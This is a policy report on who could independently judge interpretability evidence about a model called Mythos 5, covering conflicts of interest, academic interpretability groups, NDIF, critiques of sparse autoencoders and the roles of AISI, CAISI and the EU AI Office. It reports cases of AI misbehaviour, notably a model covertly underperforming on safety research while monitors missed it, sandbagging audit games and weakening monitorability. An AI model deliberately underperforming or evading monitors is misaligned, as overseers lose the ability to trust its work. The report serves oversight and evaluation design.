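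Whether generalists without ties would do better than conflicted specialists depends on how much the generalists can learn. In the earlier invented example, the tied judge is right about 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of safe models and 65% of unsafe ones. Suppose three generalists without ties are each right 65% of the time on both safe and unsafe models. Their majority would be right 72% of the time. The tied specialists would do better on average, at 81%, but they would pass 35% of unsafe models, compared with 28% for the generalists. If hearing the specialists raised each generalist's accuracy to 75%, the generalists' majority would be right 84% of the time, making it more accurate than the specialists' overall as well.

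In practice, the judges' errors would not be independent, because three generalists who hear the same persuasive witness could all make the same mistake. The choice of witnesses would matter almost as much as the choice of judges. The generalists might also struggle to think of an explanation that no witness mentioned, so at least one specialist without ties to AI developers should sit with them. Even the strictest version of the count above leaves a few candidates for that seat.

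Generalists need screening too. The FDA's committees include patient and consumer representatives, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these members' ties than to the scientists'. Some of these representatives belong to advocacy organisations that drug companies fund. Similarly, a neuroscientist with no history in AI might own AI shares or advise a charity that expects a large gift from Anthropic's founders.

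### AI systems as assistants to judges

AI systems already do some interpretability work, including parts of Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5. An AI assistant that could rerun analyses, search long transcripts and propose missing controls would let each qualified person handle more cases. If it halved the hours per case, 18 people could do the work of 36, but there would still be only 18 independent opinions.

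The 2026 evidence on reliability is mixed. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent searched for hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in models. Some tools that performed well alone didn't help the agent when it had to use them. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, which is a large part of a judge's job.

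The models in Epoch's tests also preferred their own output to better human work. If Claude helped write Anthropic's analysis and a panel then asked Claude to compare it with an outsider's criticism, the answer could be biased even if nobody at Anthropic had interfered. Using GPT-6.2 Astra instead would avoid that, but the panel would then depend on a product of Anthropic's main competitor.

An AI assistant might also do poor work without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and the model might reasonably have refused some of the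 tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Studying whether another model is deceptive is a different kind of task, but a panel would still want evidence that its assistant was not deliberately underperforming.

A panel can reduce these risks by testing the assistant on models with planted behaviours before and during the real case. It could also use an open-weight model as the assistant and run it on its own computers, so that no party could change it partway through. The safest tasks to delegate are those whose results a person can easily check. Once an assistant has pointed out that a comparison lacks a control group, a judge can verify this in minutes, but checking an assistant's opinion about what Mythos 5 believed would take nearly as much expertise as forming one.

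## University researchers as judges

Only five of the 18 candidates who passed the strictest employer screen work at a university, all in Max Tegmark's group at MIT. Universities have more potential judges than this, because the screen removed David Bau's laboratory over its grants, and McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* omitted most of the academics who study the insides of neural networks.

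### The main groups

Bau lists 11 PhD students and seven postdoctoral researchers at Northeastern University in Boston. Three of the postdocs have left, so the group is probably a little larger than the 12 people McAleese estimated. Its basic method is causal intervention. In activation patching, for example, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and sees whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using information that the activation encodes. Recent papers from the group examine how models keep track of beliefs, whether they can introspect, and which topics they have learned to avoid, all of which are closely related to the argument about what Mythos 5 believed.

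Tegmark's group studies the geometry of activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Tegmark and colleagues found concepts that a single direction cannot capture, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A probe that looks for one direction could misread such a concept. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development. Anthropic could therefore say that the leader of the only university group to pass the financial screen had already taken a side.

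Mor Geva, at Tel Aviv University, studies how information flows through language models. One paper on her publication page, *Mor Geva*, identifies a direction in the activations that indicates whether a question is answerable. The researchers tested the direction on two open-weight models, then added or removed it to check that this changed how often the models declined to answer. Yonatan Belinkov's group in Haifa measures where models store information and which components cause their decisions, according to Technion's *Relevant Projects*. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, Christopher Potts at Stanford and Laurence Aitchison at Bristol also lead relevant work.

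A fuller search would probably find a few dozen professors, whose students could help by running missing controls.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Few universities can run the largest open-weight models on their own equipment. A model with 405 billion parameters, or weights, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a laboratory would need at least 11 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it.

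The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that solves this problem. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for it, and Bau is the director. The project runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and the government had committed $6.2 million of the grant by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The computers belong to a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator. People elsewhere can run the software on their own machines, and a European counterpart, *eDIF* (2025), has similar aims.

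Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how a remote experiment works:

1. The researcher writes a short program on her own computer. It names the model, the prompt, the layer she wants to read or change, and the values she wants back.
2. The NNsight software library records these instructions as an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model. It then sends the graph to NDIF as text.
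3. NDIF's server passes the graph to a copy of the model that it keeps loaded. A very large model sits in slices on many processors, and each slice receives the whole graph.
4. The model processes the prompt, and the server carries out the researcher's operations at the layers she chose.
5. The server returns only the values she asked to save.

In one example, the program gives a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three artificial neurons in one layer to 10. This can make the model write "lie" instead of "truth". Many researchers can share one copy of a model because no one's changes are permanent.

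NDIF hosts DeepSeek-R1 models and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, including the 405-billion-parameter version. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also advertises OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and it lets researchers load other open models on demand.

NDIF lets academics do this work without a developer's money or permission. Its external advisory board has 11 members, all from universities or their computing centres. But NDIF's public funding doesn't guarantee that its users are independent. Several of its builders, including Bau, also had support from Open Philanthropy.

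### Academic tests of sparse autoencoders

A judge has to be willing to say when a popular tool doesn't show what its users think it shows. Academics have repeatedly said this about sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into named features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known tests, which was run at the University of Bristol. The researchers reasoned that a network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score meant to show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned should be much lower for a random network.

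The researchers used Pythia, an open family of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the normal model and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they also gave the normal model fresh random noise in place of each token. They took 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read passages that triggered a feature and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to distinguish passages with the right words highlighted from passages with the wrong words highlighted. The score is the chance of ranking a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

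On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. A high score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

Another measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *i*. A feature that fires only on the word "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random models, the features stayed close to single words. The researchers suggested that text already has a structure that autoencoders can pick up, and that a random network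 passes it on or even strengthens it.

Some people compared the result to a brain-imaging study in which a scanner appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. Defenders replied in a discussion thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One said that features that respond to a single word are the easiest to explain, because "fires on this word" is simple to check. A random network can therefore score well without containing anything interesting, he argued. He added that Anthropic had tried autoencoders on a random one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense of features that responded to more than one word. He still called the Bristol paper a valid contribution.

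This is a good defence of autoencoders but not of the scores. Heap and colleagues never claimed that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In Anthropic's earlier test, the automatic scores did distinguish trained from random weights, but that test used a one-layer model, so it doesn't fully answer them. In the Bristol study, random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Someone who had checked the scores only on small models would have trusted them too much on large ones.

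A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed most of the rare ones. This matters for misalignment because a model might deceive or sabotage only rarely.

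The researchers then trained autoencoders on real models while fixing some of the autoencoders' parts at random values or keeping them close to those values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. However, one of the restrictions let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity to the random starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the vector's squared length can lie in a learned direction, so these features may have learned quite a lot.

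Other researchers have looked for better tests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a random GPT-2 again got high scores, but that their features did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. A panel could ask a developer to run the same check. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable*, audited the standard set of benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. *AxBench*, from Stanford, argued that even simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, but Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply arguing that autoencoders can do better.

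Anthropic used other tools in the Mythos 5 case, but a random baseline would be useful there too. Anthropic could shuffle the activations before giving them to the natural language autoencoder (NLA). If the NLA still produced text about "building a justification", the phrase would be coming from the NLA and not from Mythos 5.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

All of these tests used open-weight models or artificial data. Korznikov and several colleagues work at HSE University in Moscow, and an American developer would be very unlikely to let them examine its private models. They could still do the work because anyone can download Gemma and Llama.

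Open-weight models are also close to the frontier in ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. But academics often study much weaker models. The largest Llama that NDIF hosts came out in July 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. That survey is two years old, and NDIF was meant to change the pattern, but a panel should still ask each candidate which models she has worked on.

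A three-month gap in benchmark scores is also little evidence of how similar two models are inside. Kimi and Claude could get the same score despite different training, features and ways of going wrong. A feature dictionary made for one won't work on the other. The Bristol results show that a measure's reliability can change with model size even within one family, so its error rate on an open-weight model is only a rough guide to its error rate on Claude.

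Academics' skill at spotting false explanations carries over to Anthropic's work, so they could probably judge the design of its comparisons from the published account. Testing a tool on Mythos 5 would require access to the model's activations, and *eDIF* describes this kind of research on closed models as practically infeasible through the interfaces that developers sell. Academics can more easily gain experience with long agent tasks, by running an open-weight model on them and recording its activations throughout.

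### Industry ties in academia

Academics who don't work for a developer may still have taken its money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined AI faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this funding to the tobacco industry's support for health research.

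Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and these papers increasingly cited one another. Researchers may also fail to disclose their industry ties. In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the papers in top journals had industry ties that could have been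 disclosed, and that most of these ties were not.

These studies cover AI or social media research in general, so they can't show how many interpretability professors have such ties. They find that ties are common but don't show how much those ties change researchers' conclusions. Still, a panel that assumed academics were independent because of their job titles would often be wrong.

**Shared papers.** NSF normally treats a reviewer as having a conflict if they have written a paper with the applicant in the past 48 months. The same rule would exclude many interpretability academics. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (Sharkey et al., 2025), a review of the field, has 29 authors. They include nine university researchers, among them Bau, Tegmark, Geva and Wattenberg, as well as Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Under the NSF rule, none of the nine could judge a finding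 by Batson or Lindsey until 2029. That seems too strict for a paper with so many authors, some of whom may barely have spoken to each other. A better rule would count only papers with a handful of authors, or co-authors who had worked closely together.

Some academics also hold positions outside their universities. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Mor Geva* describes her as both a faculty member and a visiting researcher at Google Research. Google competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, so the role would be relevant to a dispute about Claude and clearly relevant to one about Gemini. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce. Such positions can give academics experience with large models that a university cannot provide, but readers can easily overlook them when a report names only the university.

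Developers have offered academics free use of their commercial interfaces. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in credits. These credits are probably a weak source of bias, since the sums are small and the credits don't give white-box access. Bias would be a greater concern if a laboratory depended on a developer for most of its computing, but NDIF makes that less necessary.

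A professor who would never take a job at an AI developer may still be influenced by her students' hopes of getting one. If Bau's 11 PhD students followed the 2020 pattern, seven or eight of them would go into industry. Of the three postdoctoral researchers who have left his group, one is now a professor, one works at a start-up called World Labs, and one, Samuel Marks, works at Anthropic. A supervisor who publicly accused Anthropic of misreading its own evidence might worry about hurting her next student's application there, and she might have a former student on the team she was criticising.

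Contact with developers can also make academics better informed. In 2025 Bau gave talks to Anthropic's interpretability team, Transluce and Goodfire. Developers' researchers also sometimes accept outsiders' criticism of their field's tools. According to the thread on the Bristol study, Marks was among those who accepted its results as valid but thought the automatic scoring method partly explained them.

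A tenured professor keeps her salary whatever she concludes about Claude, a protection that few evaluators have. But tenure doesn't protect her students or guarantee her next grant, and Bau is still an assistant professor, a rank that usually comes before tenure.

### What money could change

Academic work is slow, though not as slow as its formal schedule suggests. The Bristol researchers posted *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* in January 2025, and it became a poster at ICLR 2026 15 months later. Anthropic revised its account of Mythos 5 in less than two months. A panel wouldn't have to wait for a conference, but it would have to find professors who could drop their teaching and other projects at short notice.

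Grants would help a lot, because they can pay for replacement teachers and for full-time research staff who are ready when a dispute begins. NDIF already works partly this way, with three software engineers and an outreach manager alongside its five lead professors. Its $9 million over four years is about $2.25 million a year, less than the roughly $3.5 million that Anthropic's employees may have given Transluce in 2025.

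Publication incentives are harder to remove with money. Academics win jobs and promotion mainly by publishing new results, and a report that a known tool gave an uninformative reading on one model adds little to a publication record. Criticism can earn credit if it contains a general lesson, as the random-network studies did. But this gives a judge a reason to look for a dramatic flaw and to lose interest if the developer's analysis turns out to be sound. Permanent staff whose contracts reward careful reviews would be less affected by these incentives than a student who needs three papers for a thesis.

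Confidentiality also makes it harder for university researchers to act as judges. If a developer can remove the activations and transcripts that support a conclusion, a student may spend months on work that she cannot publish. Many American universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, so they might have to turn down terms that an evaluator would accept. Even with more money, academics would need the developer to agree in advance on what they could publish, perhaps after a fixed delay.

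The weights are the hardest thing to share. A university could build a secure facility, but its open networks and constant staff turnover make it a poor place to keep something foreign governments might try to steal. A better option is for the developer to keep the weights and for researchers to send in their experiments. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to study a large model "without taking custody of the weights". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could support the same system for closed models.

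A developer would still have to limit what came back. Many parts of a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

An outsider who could save both *x* and *y* for enough tokens could solve for *W*. For a layer that takes 10,000 numbers as input, roughly 10,000 suitable tokens would be enough, or about 7,500 words of English. The developer could prevent this by returning only averages and final scores. Those would be enough for a control the panel had planned in advance, such as the missing comparison for the 19% figure. But a researcher who wanted to explore an odd result would find it frustrating to ask permission for each new kind of output.

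Anthropic has had an internal system for remote experiments, called Garçon, since at least 2021. It lets users run any code and gives each user a separate copy of the model, so it would need tighter controls before outsiders could use it. A grant could pay for much of that engineering, but only Anthropic can decide whether to give outsiders access.

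## Government institutes as judges

Unlike universities, governments can pay specialists without asking a developer or donor for money, and they can pass laws that force developers to give outsiders access. At the end of 2026, however, no government body has both the specialists and the legal power. The UK has a team with real interpretability experience but no right to demand a model, while the EU has that right but few known specialists.

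### The UK AI Security Institute

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government promised it another £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Only some of this money pays for interpretability. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists cyber attacks, chemistry and biology among its main subjects.

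Joseph Bloom's Model Transparency team does the work closest to the Mythos 5 dispute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group trained five models, some of them to hide their abilities during tests. A second group tried to identify these from their responses, from their activations and by retraining them, but could not do so reliably. Probing the activations was more promising than using responses alone, but the first group had planted behaviours that fooled simple probes. Retraining on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had no hidden abilities, so it could raise false alarms. A panel would want members with this kind of experience, because the team tested its tools against known answers and published the failures.

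The team has also studied how oversight of AI may weaken. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew partly on interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, charities and universities. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

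Those findings came from pre-release tests of models, which few outsiders can do. AISI can also compare models from several developers over time, so it may know whether a strange result is unique to Claude. But the monitoring it describes relies on an agent's actions and chain of thought, and so did its investigation of Mythos 5. To check the 19% figure, Bloom's team would also need the model's activations.

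### How the UK lost access and got it back

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Five months later, Anthropic did not give AISI the new Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained that the developers were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration reversed the request in October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, *Britain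 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

AISI had reported the Mythos 5 incident in August, shortly before it lost access. Nothing public suggests that the White House or Anthropic was punishing AISI, and the request also covered OpenAI's models. But an outsider would have had trouble telling a general security policy from retaliation. Even if AISI had written nothing that displeased Anthropic, a third party could still have cut off its access, so an evaluator can't manage this risk by staying on good terms with the developer.

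*Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the arrangement a system of patronage that depends on American companies and perhaps on the American government. A parliamentary report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), takes a similar view. It points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI decided that Anthropic had misread its own evidence, Anthropic could ignore that judgement.

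The committee wants statutory powers of access and independent verification of developers' safety claims. A law would help, but most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK. Whether a developer complied would then depend on how much it valued British customers, and the US government might still object.

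### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of AISI's budget. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and that June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

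CAISI inherited agreements from August 2024 under which OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to major models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, as is the White House's 2026 framework for AI, according to Curi. CAISI has also published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. It found that agents built on one of these models were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. That evaluation tested behaviour, and CAISI has much less public work on interpretability than AISI.

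CAISI would probably get Anthropic's cooperation more easily than AISI, because the US government can pressure the company in other ways. Stan reports that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. But the request to withhold models from AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, so CAISI's scientists may have little say over who gets to test a model and when.

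### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

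The Act's list does not mention activations. "Further appropriate technical means" probably covers them, but a developer could contest this in court, and a dispute about Mythos 5 might be out of date by the time of the ruling.

The Act also applies to models that a company places on the European market. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The AI Office might have had no power over a model released on those terms or used only internally by its developer. Such models are often the most capable.

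The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled research funding, innovation policy and legal compliance. In mid-2025, a year after opening, it still had no lead scientific adviser. The Act partly makes up for limited expertise by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts would have to come from the small pool counted earlier in this report.

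### Which body could judge the Mythos 5 evidence

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability expertise | A dedicated team that has published on probes and hidden behaviour | Little public record | Few known specialists, but can appoint outside experts |
| Power to demand access | None | None under its voluntary agreements | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| What it could do now | Judge the published evidence itself, and rerun the tools if Anthropic agreed | Convene a panel and press Anthropic to cooperate | Order access if the Act applies, then commission experts |

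Of the three institutes, only AISI could now give an informed verdict largely with its own staff. The other two would mostly have to commission one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares similar options for designing tests of AI models. Government staff are independent and can work with classified information, but they are expensive. Joint work with contractors brings in specialised skills but requires more coordination. Grants to outside groups allow more experimentation but give the public body less control over quality.

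The paper also warns that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. An institute that commissions a judgment on interpretability evidence therefore needs a few specialists of its own. Otherwise it may accept a report without noticing that a comparison has no control group.

The three bodies could work together. For example, the AI Office could order access and ask AISI's specialists for advice. The EU would then need an agreement on confidential information with a non-EU country, and the American government might consider it a security risk for two foreign bodies to examine an American company's most valuable model.

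### Political direction and national interests

Civil servants' salaries don't depend on Anthropic's share price, but governments have their own reasons to prefer one verdict over another. An institute inside a government department has limited protection from those preferences.

When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI, it told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A finding that an American model was deceptive could give foreign governments a reason to regulate it. CAISI's criticism of DeepSeek may be correct, but an equally blunt report on an American model would be better evidence that CAISI is independent. The EU's AI Office has the opposite problem, because it both regulates AI and promotes European AI, and a harsh verdict on Claude might help European competitors such as Mistral.

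AISI is part of a British government department. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI. Since September 2026 she has also been security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her second role gives AISI's scientists a route to ministers, but it also means one of the institute's leaders helps make policy that the institute's findings could undermine.

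The British government also wants resources from developers. In October it announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and the credits cost the companies less than their face value. Still, a minister who had just secured the credits might not welcome a public dispute between AISI and Anthropic.

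Developers contribute more directly to the Alignment Project, an AISI programme that funds outside research. By early 2026 it had £27 million, of which OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million (21%). Anthropic is also a backer. The money goes to researchers, not to AISI's own testing, so it is a weaker tie than a payment for an evaluation. But some academics AISI might want on a panel could have grants that a developer helped fund.

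ARIA, another public research funder, also has a conflict of interest, because its chair, Matt Clifford, kept that post when he took a senior role at Anthropic. The committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

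AISI has a non-financial conflict of interest in the Mythos 5 incident, which it investigated, because the incident happened in one of its own tests. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. More of the blame falls on Anthropic if the model was misaligned, and more falls on AISI if the test was badly designed. AISI should therefore not be the only judge of the case, even though it has published openly about its mistakes, much as Anthropic has.

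AISI's ordinary work creates a milder version of the same problem. It uses its findings to help companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. If its researchers advised Anthropic on a safeguard that later failed, they would be judging their own advice. AISI could assign different people to advising and judging, though an interpretability team may be too small to divide.

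Some evidence suggests that AISI can give the government bad news. In November its directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read parts of it to MPs, including the warning that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". However, Burnham was about to announce a new policy on AI safety, so the warning helped his case. A better test would be a finding that upset a company whose investment he wanted.

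### White House distrust of evaluators

In September 2026, Curi reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for those ties and for their links to effective altruism. The White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. One official told Axios that the companies had the most expertise and understood the voluntary framework, and that companies could throttle their own models if they thought the situation was dire.

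The two positions are hard to reconcile. If METR is too close to Anthropic because its staff have friends there, Anthropic's own employees are much closer. The best defence of the officials' view is that everyone knows a company has an interest in its own verdict, whereas people may trust an evaluator that only looks independent. That is a reason to label company verdicts clearly, but it leaves open who should decide when two experts disagree about what Mythos 5 believed.

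The concern about effective altruism is more about shared beliefs than money. A government could reasonably want some judges from outside that movement. Axios mentions two candidates: the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, and John Carmack, a well-known programmer whom a former Trump adviser proposed. Both would widen the range of opinion, but neither is known for interpretability, so they would be most useful alongside specialists, in the generalist role described earlier.

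Companies that police themselves can also stop doing so. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' public transparency was good but depended only on their goodwill.

### A body that oversees auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation, because accounting firms had been supervising themselves. The PCAOB inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors select particular audits and read the working papers to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board and approves its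 rules and budget.

For AI, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit that can hold auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. They also suggest accreditation with specialist endorsements. An endorsement in interpretability could require an evaluator to find planted behaviours in test models before taking on a real case.

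Such a body would be most useful where a developer has removed evidence from a published review. If it had a legal right to read the unredacted version of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, it could tell the public whether METR's conclusion followed from the evidence, without publishing Anthropic's secrets. It could also check whether the review of work by the colleague with a conflict of interest had been thorough.

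An AI overseer would not settle the underlying scientific disagreement. A PCAOB inspector can check an audit against detailed accounting standards, but two competent evaluators might meet every standard an AI overseer set and still disagree about what Mythos 5 believed.

A board would also need specialists from the same small pool. If it hired six of the 18 people who passed the strictest screen, only 12 would remain to do the evaluations. There are currently four embedded assessors at OpenAI and a few other evaluators, so for now a small office that borrowed specialists for each inspection would make more sense than a full-sized board.

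A board would not be safe from politics either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the provision failed in the Senate. That summer the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the new head of the SEC. A law could give an AI board's members fixed terms and protect its budget, but the legislature could later change that law.

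### A roster, a levy and better pay

Governments could keep a standing roster of experts instead of searching for a panel after each dispute. They would screen members in advance and pay each one to keep some time free. Suppose, as an invented example, that a roster has 12 members who each reserve one day a week, at a full-time rate of £200,000 a year. It would cost

12 × 0.2 × £200,000 = £480,000 a year,

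or about 0.7% of AISI's £66 million. If each member had a 50% chance of being available and free of conflicts in a particular dispute, the roster could fill a panel of three about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for the five senior candidates left by the strictest screen.

A roster is the cheapest of these proposals and the quickest to set up. The payments would also help academics, who get little credit for careful reviews. The roster's main weakness is that members would still need a developer's permission to examine a closed model, so it would work best attached to a body with legal powers like the AI Office's. Someone outside the government of the day should choose the panel from the roster, perhaps by lot among those with the right skills, so that ministers can't pick the most convenient members.

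A levy could pay for both the roster and permanent staff. If five developers split AISI's £66 million equally, each would pay £13.2 million. A levy set by law is safer than voluntary contributions such as OpenAI's pledge to the Alignment Project, though companies could still lobby the legislature for a smaller budget. A levy would also not change ministers' interest in attracting investment.

Higher pay would help recruitment. The maximum on the ordinary American federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, slightly less than the annual rate at which Anthropic pays its trainees. Congress already lets the SEC and some other financial regulators pay more. An extra $200,000 each for 20 interpretability specialists would cost $4 million a year, which is little for a government but a lot for a centre that started with $10 million. The raise wouldn't match the shares that developers offer, but it might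 be enough for people who want to do public work and can't justify the loss of income to their families.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Burnham told MPs that independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks effectively, and might be embedded within the companies to do so. American nuclear regulation has worked roughly this way since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. They work there full-time, watch operations and maintenance, and call in specialists from the regional office when a problem is beyond their expertise.

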